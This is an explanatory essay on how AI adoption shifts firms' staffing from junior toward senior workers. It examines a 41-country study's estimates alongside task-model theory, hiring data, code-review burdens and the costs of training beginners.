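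A hiring freeze may also be temporary, so the junior share may not settle 1.9 points lower. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI makes workers more productive, helps them learn faster, or both. When AI only raises productivity, the firm freezes junior hiring at first but returns to its old ratio of juniors to seniors in the long run, perhaps after the ratio swings back and forth. When AI speeds up learning, the long-run ratio falls, and the drop in the junior share may become permanent. An estimate based on the first few years after adoption could fit either case. It would take several more years of data to show whether adopters rebuild their junior ranks.

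### Differences between countries

Business Standard reports that the shift away from juniors occurred in many countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. These economies differ widely in industry, labor law and income, so the pattern is not confined to American companies' home market or to one type of economy. However, if the country results use the same affiliate design, the British estimate would cover an American bank's London office, for example, but not a British retailer's shops.

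A list of countries where the junior share fell is limited evidence of AI's effect. If AI had no effect anywhere, the share would still fall by chance in about half of the 41 countries. If AI lowered the share by exactly 1.9 points everywhere, some countries with few affiliates in the data would probably show no fall. Distinguishing between these cases requires knowing how many of the 41 estimates are negative and how precise each one is.

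The somewhat deeper junior losses that the authors report for richer and more digitized economies concern the number of juniors, not their share of the workforce. Consider two countries where a typical affiliate starts with 30 juniors and 70 seniors:

| | Junior employment | Senior employment | Total employment | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | −5% | +4.5% | +1.7% | 30% → 28.0% |
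| Poorer country | −1% | +8.9% | +5.9% | 30% → 28.0% |

The junior share falls by the same amount in both countries, although juniors in the richer one lose five times as much. A map of changes in the junior share could therefore look uniform even if young applicants' prospects varied considerably between countries.

The 3% average also depends on where the affiliates are. If 70% of them were in rich countries and lost 4% of their juniors, the rest could have lost less than 1% and the average would still be 3%. The average may well be weighted toward the countries with the best employment data.

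The reliability of the difference between richer and poorer economies depends on its standard error, which is larger than that of either group if the two estimates are independent. Suppose juniors lost 4% in richer countries, with a standard error of 1 point, and 2% in poorer ones, with a standard error of 1.5. The difference would be 2 points with a standard error of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8, so chance could easily account for it. It would also be hard to tell whether wealth or digitization mattered, because rich countries tend to be highly digitized. Affiliates in rich countries may have more office work for AI to do, while those in highly digitized countries may find it easier to connect AI to their existing systems. To separate the two effects, researchers would need enough affiliates in countries that are rich but less digitized, or digitized but less rich.

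## How can AI save junior labor and expand senior labor in the same occupation?

An occupation contains many tasks, and AI may take over some while people keep the rest. In the task model that economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, a firm produces output by completing a set of tasks, and it assigns each one to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarizes two opposing effects of automation in this model. The displacement effect lowers labor demand because machines take over tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect raises it because the firm produces more and because new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use "productivity effect" more narrowly, for an effect on the whole firm, and they count a new task for one type of worker as a change in that type's task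 content.

Imagine a software firm that completes 100 projects a year, each of which takes 100 hours of junior work and 50 hours of senior work. It buys an AI assistant that does 30 hours of the juniors' routine coding on each project. Someone has to check what the assistant writes, which adds 5 hours of senior work. Each project now costs less, so the firm may lower its price and sell more of them:

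| | Before AI | With AI, 100 projects | With AI, 120 projects | With AI, 150 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hours | 10,000 | 7,000 | 8,400 | 10,500 |
| Senior hours | 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,600 | 8,250 |

With 120 projects, the firm needs 16% fewer junior hours and 32% more senior hours, even though both groups are programmers. Junior hours exceed their old level only if the firm sells at least 43% more projects. But however many projects it sells, the firm uses about 1.3 junior hours for each senior hour, down from 2.

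Either effect can prevail. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites a 2020 study in which Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. It also cites census research showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so new tasks have mattered a great deal over the long run. A machine's abilities therefore don't determine what happens to employment, a point that *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also draws from Acemoglu and Restrepo's work.

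Radiology shows that software can take over part of a job without making the people who do the rest of it unnecessary. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people ten years ago to stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides looking for abnormalities, they check scans against patients' histories, judge how urgent a case is and sign the report. The shortage doesn't show that AI raised demand for radiologists, because an aging population also needs more scans.

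### Separating the productivity effect from task content

The number of juniors that an affiliate employs depends on its sales, the share of those sales that it spends on juniors, and what each junior costs. Suppose that it sells €10 million worth of services, spends 12% of this on juniors and pays each of them €40,000. It then employs 30. If AI raises sales by 2% but lowers the juniors' share of spending from 12% to 11.4%, a drop of 5%, the affiliate employs 29.1 juniors, or about 3% fewer. In a simplified version of the decomposition, rather than the study's own notation:

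percentage change in demand for a type of worker ≈ productivity effect + change in that type's task content

For juniors in this example, the 2% productivity effect and the −5% change in task content add up to about −3%. The productivity effect is the same for everyone at the firm, but the change in task content differs by type of worker. Adding the two effects works only for small changes. For large ones, like those at the software firm, the effects multiply.

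Researchers observe only the total change for each type of worker, so they need a way to split it. The following invented affiliate has 30 juniors and 70 seniors, and 40% of each group work in occupations that are exposed to AI:

| | Jobs before | Productivity effect | Change in task content | Total change | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors, exposed occupations | 12 | +2% | −12% | −10% | 10.8 |
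| Juniors, other occupations | 18 | +2% | 0% | +2% | 18.4 |
| Seniors, exposed occupations | 28 | +2% | +12% | +14% | 31.9 |
| Seniors, other occupations | 42 | +2% | 0% | +2% | 42.8 |

Together, these changes lower the junior share by 1.9 percentage points, as in the study's main estimate. But a researcher who sees only the four total changes has five unknowns (one productivity effect and four changes in task content), so many combinations fit. For example, the productivity effect could be 8%, with task content changing by −18% for exposed juniors, +6% for exposed seniors and −6% for everyone else.

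If AI doesn't change the work in unexposed occupations, comparing them with exposed ones can show whether AI saves or expands labor. Any growth in unexposed occupations must then come from the productivity effect, which is 2%. Subtracting this from the changes in exposed occupations gives −12% for juniors and +12% for seniors.

This assumption can also be checked, because it implies that junior and senior employment in unexposed occupations should grow at the same rate. They did not in the earlier example of a 2-point shift between occupations, where senior employment in other occupations grew by 3% and junior employment did not grow. Estimating the productivity effect from senior employment would give 3%, while estimating it from junior employment would give zero. That example and this one have nearly the same headline changes in junior and senior employment, so those changes alone are weak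 evidence about productivity.

### What the comparison assumes

AI probably affects some work in occupations with low exposure scores, because the scores only roughly predict actual use. If AI saves 3% of labor in the unexposed occupations and the true productivity effect is 5%, employment there would grow by 2%, and the researcher would put the productivity effect at 2%. That estimate would overstate the seniors' gain in task content, which would be 9% rather than 12%, and understate the juniors' loss, which would be 15%.

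The method also assumes that growth raises demand for every type of worker by the same percentage. An affiliate with 10% more customers may need 10% more programmers but no more receptionists. The method would then count the extra programmers as a gain in task content even if AI had not changed what programmers do. This error would push the estimates for exposed juniors and exposed seniors in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why one group would shrink while the other grew.

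Changes in pay can also make employment understate both the rise in demand for seniors and the drop in demand for juniors. If adopters compete for experienced engineers and drive up their salaries, they will hire fewer than they would have at the old salaries. If junior pay falls, firms may keep some juniors they would otherwise have let go.

### What Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* finds that senior employment moved toward exposed occupations. This supports the view that AI expands senior labor, because a productivity effect alone would have raised senior employment in all occupations alike. For juniors, only the point estimates suggest a move away from exposed occupations. The evidence of modest productivity gains is suggestive and depends on the assumptions of the model used to derive it. Data on output per worker would measure productivity more directly.

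The evidence is therefore weaker for saving junior labor than for expanding senior labor. The estimated 3% fall in junior employment gives some further support for the saving of junior labor. If AI made adopters more productive, their growth should have raised demand for juniors, so a 3% fall in junior employment would mean that junior task content fell by more than 3%. But this argument requires both the fall and the productivity gain to be real, and the study reports the productivity gain with caution.

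The smaller junior share can't fill this gap by itself. The productivity effect raises junior and senior employment by the same percentage, so it has almost no effect on the share. What moves the share is the difference between the two changes in task content. These three invented cases all start with 30 juniors and 70 seniors and leave out the productivity effect:

| Change in junior task content | Change in senior task content | Juniors after | Seniors after | Junior share after |
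|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0% | 27.0 | 70.0 | 27.8% |
| 0% | +10% | 30.0 | 77.0 | 28.0% |
| +5% | +15% | 31.5 | 80.5 | 28.1% |

AI saves junior labor only in the top row. In the bottom row it expands junior labor, but the junior share falls by almost as much. A fall of about 2 points in the share is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. The shift between occupations is so important to the study because it provides separate evidence about juniors and seniors.

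### "Labor-expanding" and "labor-augmenting"

"Labor-expanding" describes an outcome, whereas "labor-augmenting", in its older technical sense, describes how a technology works. Economists write a firm's output as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *A* × *L*)

where *K* is capital, such as machines and software, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* is how much each of them gets done. A labor-augmenting technology raises *A*. If *A* rises by 20%, five workers can do what six did before, and each unit of work costs the firm less.

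Whether the firm then wants more workers depends on how much more work it buys at the lower cost. If ε is the percentage by which the amount of work it wants rises when the cost falls by 1%, the number of workers it wants is proportional to *A*^(ε − 1). With a 20% rise in *A*, demand for workers falls by about 9% if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 20% if ε is 2. The same labor-augmenting technology can therefore be labor-saving at one firm and labor-expanding at another.

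For one type of worker among several, ε has two parts. In a standard model of a competitive firm,

ε = (1 − *s*)σ + *s*η

where *s* is this type's share of the firm's costs, σ measures how easily the firm can use this type in place of others, and η measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that juniors account for 20% of costs, that σ is 0.5 because juniors are a poor substitute for seniors, and that η is 1.5. Then ε for juniors is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.7. If an AI tool makes juniors 20% more productive and does nothing for seniors, the firm will want about 5% fewer juniors and nearly 4% more seniors.

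A tool that helps only juniors can lead a firm to employ fewer juniors and more seniors. If each junior drafts 20% more reports and a senior still has to review every one, reviewing soon limits how many reports the firm can finish. The firm needs more seniors to handle the extra sales, while fewer juniors can supply all the drafts. No task has passed from a junior to a machine or a senior, but the simplified formula would still show a loss of junior task content, because the share of sales that the firm spends on juniors falls.

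Studies often find that AI helps inexperienced workers most. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites a field study in which access to an AI conversational assistant raised workers' productivity by 15% on average, with larger gains for the less experienced and less skilled. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* describes a possible new kind of productivity paradox, in which AI helps each junior do more while firms need fewer juniors. Evidence that a chatbot makes beginners better at their work therefore doesn't contradict evidence that firms adopting AI employ fewer beginners.

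Older models of technology and pay treated every new technology as augmenting, and *Tasks at Work* (2026) explains how this assumption led to some of their conclusions. In the standard versions, a technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises unskilled workers' real wages too, even as inequality grows. Such a model would imply that an AI tool for seniors must also raise juniors' wages. In the task model, juniors' wages need not rise, because the tool may also let the firm automate their tasks.

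### Substitution and growth in earlier AI adoption

Menaka Hampole and three colleagues measured these opposing effects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They searched online résumés for the employees who build AI applications at each firm, and used language models to extract what those applications do. They then compared the applications with the tasks in each occupation. For example, if a bank's engineers had built a program to detect suspicious payments, its fraud analysts' tasks would show high exposure, but its lawyers' tasks would not.

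Firms became less likely to ask for the skills that their own AI applications covered. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, relative demand for the related skills fell by 2% in the firm's later job postings. This estimate compares tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, so a general slowdown in hiring can't explain it. It is direct evidence that AI substitutes for labor in specific tasks, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink have to infer from changes in employment.

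Hampole and colleagues found that AI's effect on a whole occupation depends on how exposure to AI is spread across its tasks. Suppose AI saves two workers eight hours each in a 40-hour week. One used to spend those hours on expense reports, which AI now files, so she can spend them on work that AI does not affect. The other, a customer service agent, saves a little time on every task. He has no unaffected task to move to, so his employer may need fewer agents. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%.

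The same mechanism could affect juniors and seniors differently within an occupation. If AI can help with nearly everything a junior does but only one part of a senior's job, the senior has more other tasks to turn to. Hampole and colleagues didn't test this because they compared occupations, not ranks.

Hampole and colleagues also found that adoption led to faster growth in firms' revenue, productivity, profits and employment, which largely made up for the losses from substitution. Within firms, employment in highly paid, heavily exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. But adopters employ many people in these highly paid occupations, so when the researchers included adopters' growth, the occupations' share of total employment rose slightly relative to that of less exposed, low-paid ones.

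Some occupations still lost employment share. The share in business, finance and engineering fell the most, by nearly 2% over five years. Food preparation and serving also lost share, even though AI hardly affects the work itself, because restaurants and similar employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly than adopters did. Classifying workers by how exposed their tasks are to AI would miss this loss.

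Their estimates support the idea that strong substitution can coexist with small changes in total employment, but they don't confirm the 41-country result for juniors and seniors. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older forms of AI, such as programs that a firm's own engineers built for one purpose. A chatbot that any employee can use may affect more tasks in each job, leaving workers with fewer unaffected tasks to move to. The evidence of productivity gains from this older AI is also much firmer than the evidence in the 41-country study.

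### Does the effect belong to AI or to the economy?

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the economy determines how AI affects labor. He criticizes a proposal by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson to encourage "pro-worker" AI that makes human expertise more valuable. Tadepalli accepts that the task model clearly distinguishes automating a task from making workers better at it, but argues that this distinction predicts what happens to jobs only if everything else in the economy stays fixed.

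Fertilizer is one of his examples. It automates none of a farmer's tasks but raises each worker's output. Because people don't eat much more when food becomes cheaper, farms need fewer workers. He takes another example, bank tellers, from an essay by David Oks. Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but teller employment grew because banks opened more branches. It fell later, when the iPhone, which wasn't designed to replace tellers, made mobile banking possible and customers stopped needing branches.

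Tadepalli also discusses Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's own example of a tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions. It could make examiners' expertise more valuable by sparing them hours of searching. But the patent office could also use the time saved to employ fewer examiners, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge. Tadepalli concludes that nobody can certify in advance that such a tool will be good for workers, so research grants and prizes for pro-worker AI have no sound basis. He finds it more coherent to change employers' incentives through taxes and other policies, but sees these as ways to redistribute the gains.

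His argument is a good reason not to assume that AI will always save junior labor. At the software firm, the same assistant reduced junior hours when sales grew by 20% and increased them when sales grew by 50%. Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimated what happened at particular companies between 2021 and early 2026, with the customers, wages and AI tools of those years. If AI later becomes good at reviewing code as well as writing it, seniors may lose the extra work they gained.

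But the objection is weaker against the finding about the mix of staff. Higher sales raise demand for juniors and seniors alike, at least if the productivity effect is the same for both. Customers' response to lower prices therefore affects how many people a firm employs, but not how many juniors it wants for each senior. The software firm needed about 1.3 junior hours per senior hour whether it completed 100 projects or 150. The ratio could still change, because a firm might give routine coding to juniors again if their pay fell far enough or the AI became more expensive.

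Tadepalli's examples are more troubling for anyone who wants to extend the result beyond adopters. A study of banks that installed cash machines could have measured the machines' effect on tellers correctly and still left readers unprepared for mobile banking. An affiliate may also grow by taking customers from competitors. If those competitors are in the comparison group, the study will count the shift twice and overstate the productivity effect. The same double counting would occur if an adopter hired a comparison affiliate's engineers. The senior workers the adopter adds may then only replace those its competitors no longer need.

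*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes firms that replaced labor with AI at a twentieth or less of the cost, but cautions that total labor demand could still rise if firms needed enough new people to deploy and maintain AI systems. Those people might work for software suppliers or consultancies, and so not appear among an adopter's staff. To find out whether demand for junior labor is falling across the economy, researchers would also have to follow those employers and the adopters' competitors.

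## Why would AI replace junior tasks more than senior ones?

In experiments, generative AI tends to help beginners most. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) lists several examples. In one, by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT helped people, especially the less able, work faster and produce better results. Another found unusually large productivity gains among inexperienced software developers. Yet firms that adopt such tools then employ relatively fewer beginners. Raymond and Dillon found that quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot because of an early software review, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change.

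The experiments and the hiring data measure different things. In an experiment, researchers give people a task, with or without AI, and compare the results, so novices keep the task whatever the outcome. But a firm can decide that it no longer needs beginners to do that task.

The decomposition in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* shows how demand changed for each type of worker, but not why juniors would lose task content while seniors gain it. The study's two authors have suggested reasons elsewhere, Chandar in work with Brynjolfsson and Chen, and Klein Teeselink in work with Daniel Carey and in an interview. Other economists have suggested more. A full explanation has to cover seniors as well as juniors, because most of the fall in the junior share comes from senior growth.

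### Textbook knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people have written down and digitized, and complements tacit knowledge, which they acquire through experience. Codified knowledge is the core of formal education, so it is most of what a beginner brings to a first job. A new accounting graduate knows the rules for depreciating a machine, but those rules also appear in the text used to train language models. An accountant with 15 years' experience knows which client's inventory figures need a second look. If AI supplies the rules for almost nothing, the graduate's knowledge loses value, while the experienced accountant can apply hers to more clients.

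This argument accounts for both junior losses and senior gains, and the evidence for it is suggestive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Young workers' losses also occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to support their work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

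The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations shrinks when the researchers control for how much education each occupation requires. One possible explanation is that something unrelated to AI hurt graduate occupations. Another is that AI affects these occupations by replacing what people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They mention both possibilities but can't distinguish between them with their data.

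Hiring at companies that adopted Copilot is also ambiguous. Raymond and Dillon found that new hires into experienced software engineering roles had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. External hiring into these roles fell by about 13% while internal moves held steady, so the companies relied more on people who already knew their systems. Both changes fit with tacit knowledge becoming more valuable. But the new hires were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate, which is odd if formal education is losing value. An advanced degree may, however, reflect ability or research practice more than textbook knowledge.

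If the argument is right, graduates who have done long work placements should fare better than those with the same degree and no experience. Seniors would also be safe only as long as their knowledge stays unwritten. A company that records its engineers' design decisions and the reasons for them turns tacit knowledge into codified knowledge that an AI system can use.

### Simple tasks and complex tasks

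Hosseini and Lichtinger's framework, which they revised in May 2026, is based on the tasks people do rather than on what they know. It ranks a firm's tasks by complexity, from the simplest at *x* = 0 to the most complex at *x* = 1. Seniors' advantage over juniors grows with complexity, so juniors do every task below a boundary *x̂* and seniors do the rest. At the boundary, a unit of work costs the firm the same whether a junior or a senior does it.

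AI changes this in two ways. It takes over all tasks up to a point α, which lies below *x̂*, so only juniors lose tasks to it. It also makes people more productive in the tasks that remain, raising juniors' output by a proportion δ_J and seniors' by δ_S. In line with the experiments, δ_J is at least as large as δ_S. The change in the firm's demand for juniors then has three parts:

change in junior labor = − labor on tasks that AI takes over + change in labor on tasks that juniors keep + labor on tasks that juniors take over from seniors

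The middle part is usually negative. Hosseini and Lichtinger call it a productivity effect, but unlike Chandar and Klein Teeselink, they hold the firm's output fixed. The firm then needs fewer juniors when they work faster, unless it can easily substitute one task for another. A hospital, for example, can't make up for missing diagnoses by typing more letters, because the two tasks complement each other.

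Only the last part raises demand for juniors. Because AI helps them more, they can take over some work that seniors used to do. The boundary moves up to a new point *x̂*′, where

seniors' relative productivity at *x̂*′ = (1 + δ_J) ÷ (1 + δ_S) × seniors' relative productivity at *x̂*

With gains of 20% for juniors and 5% for seniors, the boundary moves to where the seniors' advantage is 14% larger than at the old boundary. Juniors take on more tasks if that advantage rises slowly with complexity than if it rises steeply.

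A firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors shows how the parts combine. In this invented case, the firm needs a fixed amount of each task for every unit of output. AI takes over the work of three juniors and brings the productivity gains just mentioned. Juniors also take over some work that used to occupy two seniors and now occupies three juniors:

| | Juniors | Seniors | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
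| Before AI | 30 | 70 | 30.0% |
| AI takes over simple tasks | 27 | 70 | 27.8% |
| Everyone works faster at the remaining tasks | 22.5 | 66.7 | 25.2% |
| Juniors take over some senior tasks | 25.5 | 64.8 | 28.2% |
| Output grows by 15% | 29.3 | 74.5 | 28.2% |

If AI had only made people faster and moved the boundary, without taking over any tasks, the firm would have needed 28 juniors and 64.8 seniors to produce its original output. It would employ fewer juniors than before, but their share would have risen slightly, to 30.2%. The share falls in this example because AI takes over simple tasks. AI can therefore help beginners more than experts at any given task and still take over so many of the beginners' tasks that the firm wants relatively fewer beginners.

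The framework explains the growth in senior employment less well. When tasks complement each other, AI never increases the senior labor needed for a given output, so if wages don't change, a firm that employs 6.7% more seniors must produce at least 6.7% more. That would be a large increase to get from the "modest" productivity gains that Chandar and Klein Teeselink tentatively report, although output can grow by more than productivity if customers respond strongly to lower prices. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that rising senior employment may reflect growth or wage changes that their framework leaves out.

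They tested these task changes directly, using a language model to extract tasks from 355,013 job postings by 1,000 American firms. They compared postings from before ChatGPT's launch with those from 2023 to early April 2025. At adopters, exposed tasks became less common in junior postings. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, a task's growth in junior postings was about 4 percentage points lower at adopters than at other firms. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 points. Senior postings showed no such decline. But the junior estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it provides limited evidence that junior tasks were lost.

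The researchers found no sign that typically senior tasks had moved into junior postings. The estimates were close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative. Such a shift is the one force in the framework that would help juniors, so that force may be weak in practice. Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also fit the assumption that AI mainly takes over junior work. In typically junior occupations, people handed the task over to the model in more than half of the interactions, compared with 40% in typically senior ones. However, these figures compare occupations, so they do not show differences between junior and senior workers within the same occupation, such as law.

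An experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* is a cleaner test of whether complexity matters. Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level capacity. They randomly told some that the work was standardized and others that it required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. If firms wanted fewer juniors only because each had become more productive, the difficulty of the work should not have mattered. The choice was hypothetical, though, with no real budget or applicant.

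Hiring by employers that adopted Copilot shows that tasks alone don't fully explain the gap between juniors and seniors. Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each technical role involved before the tool arrived. Among juniors, a one-standard-deviation increase in coding was associated with 6.8% lower quarterly hiring a year after the software review. They found no such relationship among experienced workers, even though some also held roles with a lot of coding. Employers may have valued something that experienced engineers bring to the same kind of role, such as the tacit knowledge that Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasize, or they may have given those engineers harder coding work.

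The long decline of routine office work may account for some of what looks like a new effect of AI. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored all 19,265 tasks in the O*NET database by whether they involve execution, such as drafting a report, or evaluation, such as deciding whether the report is right. White-collar occupations with more execution grew more slowly, consistent with the task explanation, but they had done so in every period since 2012, and the gap did not widen after 2022. Gan also found no evidence that young workers in these occupations had fared worse, though the household survey he used could not detect a slowdown in hiring.

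### Easy and expert tasks within a job

Klein Teeselink and Carey ask what is left of a job once AI does part of it. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), they analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings for occupations with many tasks exposed to AI fell by 6.1% on average. The effect also depended on which tasks AI could do, so two equally exposed jobs could change in opposite ways.

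The researchers give the example of a human resources specialist who spends part of the week on paperwork and the rest on disputes between employees. If AI does the paperwork, the employer needs someone who can handle disputes nearly all week. Fewer people can do that, so pay rises. In other jobs, AI does the part that requires the most expertise. More people can then do what remains, so pay falls. The researchers place junior software engineers in this group.

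This is consistent with Hosseini and Lichtinger's view that AI takes over simple tasks, because the two pairs of researchers judge simplicity differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare a task with others in the firm, while the other pair compares it with others in the same job. Writing a routine function is simple compared with designing a whole system, but it may be the hardest thing a junior programmer does, so automating it can remove what counts as an expert task in that job.

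The argument helps to explain the shift toward seniors mainly where AI does the easy part of a job. If AI does the paperwork, a beginner who isn't ready to handle disputes has nowhere to start. The firm may hire someone more experienced, or keep the entry-level post and ask more of applicants. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* summarizes a study by Westby and colleagues that found evidence of higher demands in software. Junior vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, and employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained. But Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the education or experience of the junior software engineers hired by companies that adopted Copilot. Employers may have asked for more without getting it, or these companies may not have raised their standards.

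Where AI does the expert part of a job, the effect on employment is hard to predict. Lower requirements let more people apply and lower pay makes them cheaper to employ, so a firm might hire more beginners. The effect on pay is easier to predict. In an interview with Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink described early evidence that salaries rose in jobs where AI could do the low-expertise tasks, compared with equally exposed jobs where it could do the high-expertise ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the change for young workers was in employment rather than base pay. Both results could be right if advertised salaries respond sooner than the pay of people who already have jobs.

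The 39-country study also found that postings for whole occupations fell less in countries with strong digital infrastructure. The later finding, reported by Business Standard, was that junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell somewhat more in more digitized economies. Both findings could be true, because a highly digitized economy could lose more junior jobs and still advertise more jobs overall if its firms wanted enough additional senior workers.

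Postings fell more where employment protection was strict. The researchers think firms there hesitate to hire people they may later be unable to dismiss. If so, some firms are cutting recruitment before AI has taken over any tasks. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his separate British findings might reflect this kind of uncertainty rather than automation that had already happened. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest something similar for the United States, where junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release, sooner than automation usually takes effect. In their model, a firm that expects AI to do a job in two years may prefer leaving the post empty now to dismissing someone later. The decline could be temporary if firms have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do.

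### Checking what AI produces

The need to check AI's work might explain why a firm would want more seniors for the same amount of output, which these arguments about lost junior tasks do not. Klein Teeselink told Singh that he no longer writes code for his research. He describes what he wants to an AI agent, a program that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and then checks the result. He may therefore no longer need a research assistant to write code, but someone still has to know whether the code is correct.

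Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how checking changes when software companies adopt AI. Their data come from Jellyfish, which helps employers track their engineering teams' work, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times, and looked separately at agents and at assistants, which suggest code to a programmer.

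Agents increased the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. A pull request is a batch of code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Assistants produced smaller increases of 12% and 5%, neither of which was statistically significant. But the number of completed tasks and projects rose only slightly, by amounts that chance could explain, and for agents the results rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

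Extra review work offset much of the gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for revision. If a team used to review 100 pull requests a week at one hour each, and now reviews 123 at an hour and a quarter each, its review work grows from 100 hours to about 154. The hour and a quarter is invented, and a longer review can include time in a queue, but review work clearly increased. In many teams, experienced engineers do most of it.

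This explanation fits the 41-country pattern in a way the task framework doesn't. Checking what AI produces raises the amount of senior work per unit of output, so a firm can want more seniors even if its sales hardly grow. The explanation is also compatible with modest productivity gains, because the checking bottleneck keeps much of the extra code from reaching customers. It would also explain why senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations, where AI produces the most material to check.

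But it remains unproven that a shortage of reviewers creates more senior jobs. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but their estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. These figures don't separate juniors from seniors. A firm with a backlog can also let work wait or check less of it instead of hiring more seniors.

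Gan describes the choice to check less with a simple formula. Software tests can check a share *m* of the work automatically, and people check as much of the rest as they have time for:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (available checking time ÷ time needed to check everything else)

In his example, tests check 20% of the work and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If AI doubles the work and the number of staff stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. If tests can check everything, the share stays at 100%. Experienced people should therefore gain most where mistakes are expensive and software can't find them.

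Scientific reviewing gives one indication of how people cope with more work to review. Gan found that at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the number of reviews per paper had stayed at about four since 2021, but after 2022 the reviews became shorter and reviewers became less confident in their judgments. The conference kept up with the extra papers partly by examining each one less thoroughly. Its reviewers are volunteers, though, so this is weak evidence of what a bank would do with code that moves its customers' money.

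The German managers did not plan to hire more supervisors either. They considered human oversight slightly more important for complex tasks, by 0.15 points, but they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both experienced workers and beginners over the following two years. Rost and Stephany had predicted that experienced hiring would rise. Their survey shows a shift toward seniors only in the sense that managers expected senior hiring to fall less than junior hiring, whereas the 41-country study finds that adopters' affiliates gained seniors relative to other affiliates.

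### Who pays for a beginner's training?

In their first year, many beginners cost a firm more than their work is worth, and the firm hires them partly for what they will be able to do later. Their routine work helps pay for their training. The economists Garicano and Rayo, as summarized by Hosseini and Lichtinger, warn that this exchange may break down if AI does the routine work.

A firm might pay a graduate €40,000 a year and use €15,000 worth of senior staff time to teach her. If her routine work saves the firm €50,000, she costs it €5,000 in the first year, which it earns back if she stays. Once AI can do the same routine work for €5,000, her work saves the firm only €5,000, and her first-year cost rises to €50,000. The firm must then recover ten times as much from her later work, and a competitor that did not pay for her training may hire her away.

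She could accept lower pay in return for the training. To leave the firm as well off as before, she would have to work for nothing and pay it €5,000. Few graduates can afford this, and borrowing is difficult. Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that nobody can verify tacit knowledge from outside or repossess it if the borrower defaults. Beginners can offer little except their labor, which AI has just made less valuable.

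If this explanation is right, firms should cut junior hiring most where training is expensive and workers can easily take their skills elsewhere, and less where contracts or specialized skills make workers likely to stay. The available evidence doesn't test this. A firm that has lost its routine junior tasks to AI needs fewer juniors anyway, so the training and task explanations predict similar headcounts. Their predictions would differ for beginners whom a firm could still use for other work but no longer finds worth training.

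Automating routine work may also affect who teaches beginners, even if the number of beginners stays the same. Ide models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and eventually becomes as skilled as that expert. The best experts can train several novices at once, and the economy grows as their methods spread. For example, a leading architect might need ten novices for a project. If AI does half of their tasks, she takes only five, and the other five work for a less skilled architect. The economy produces more right away and nobody is out of work, but five people learn inferior methods and later pass them on to their own novices.

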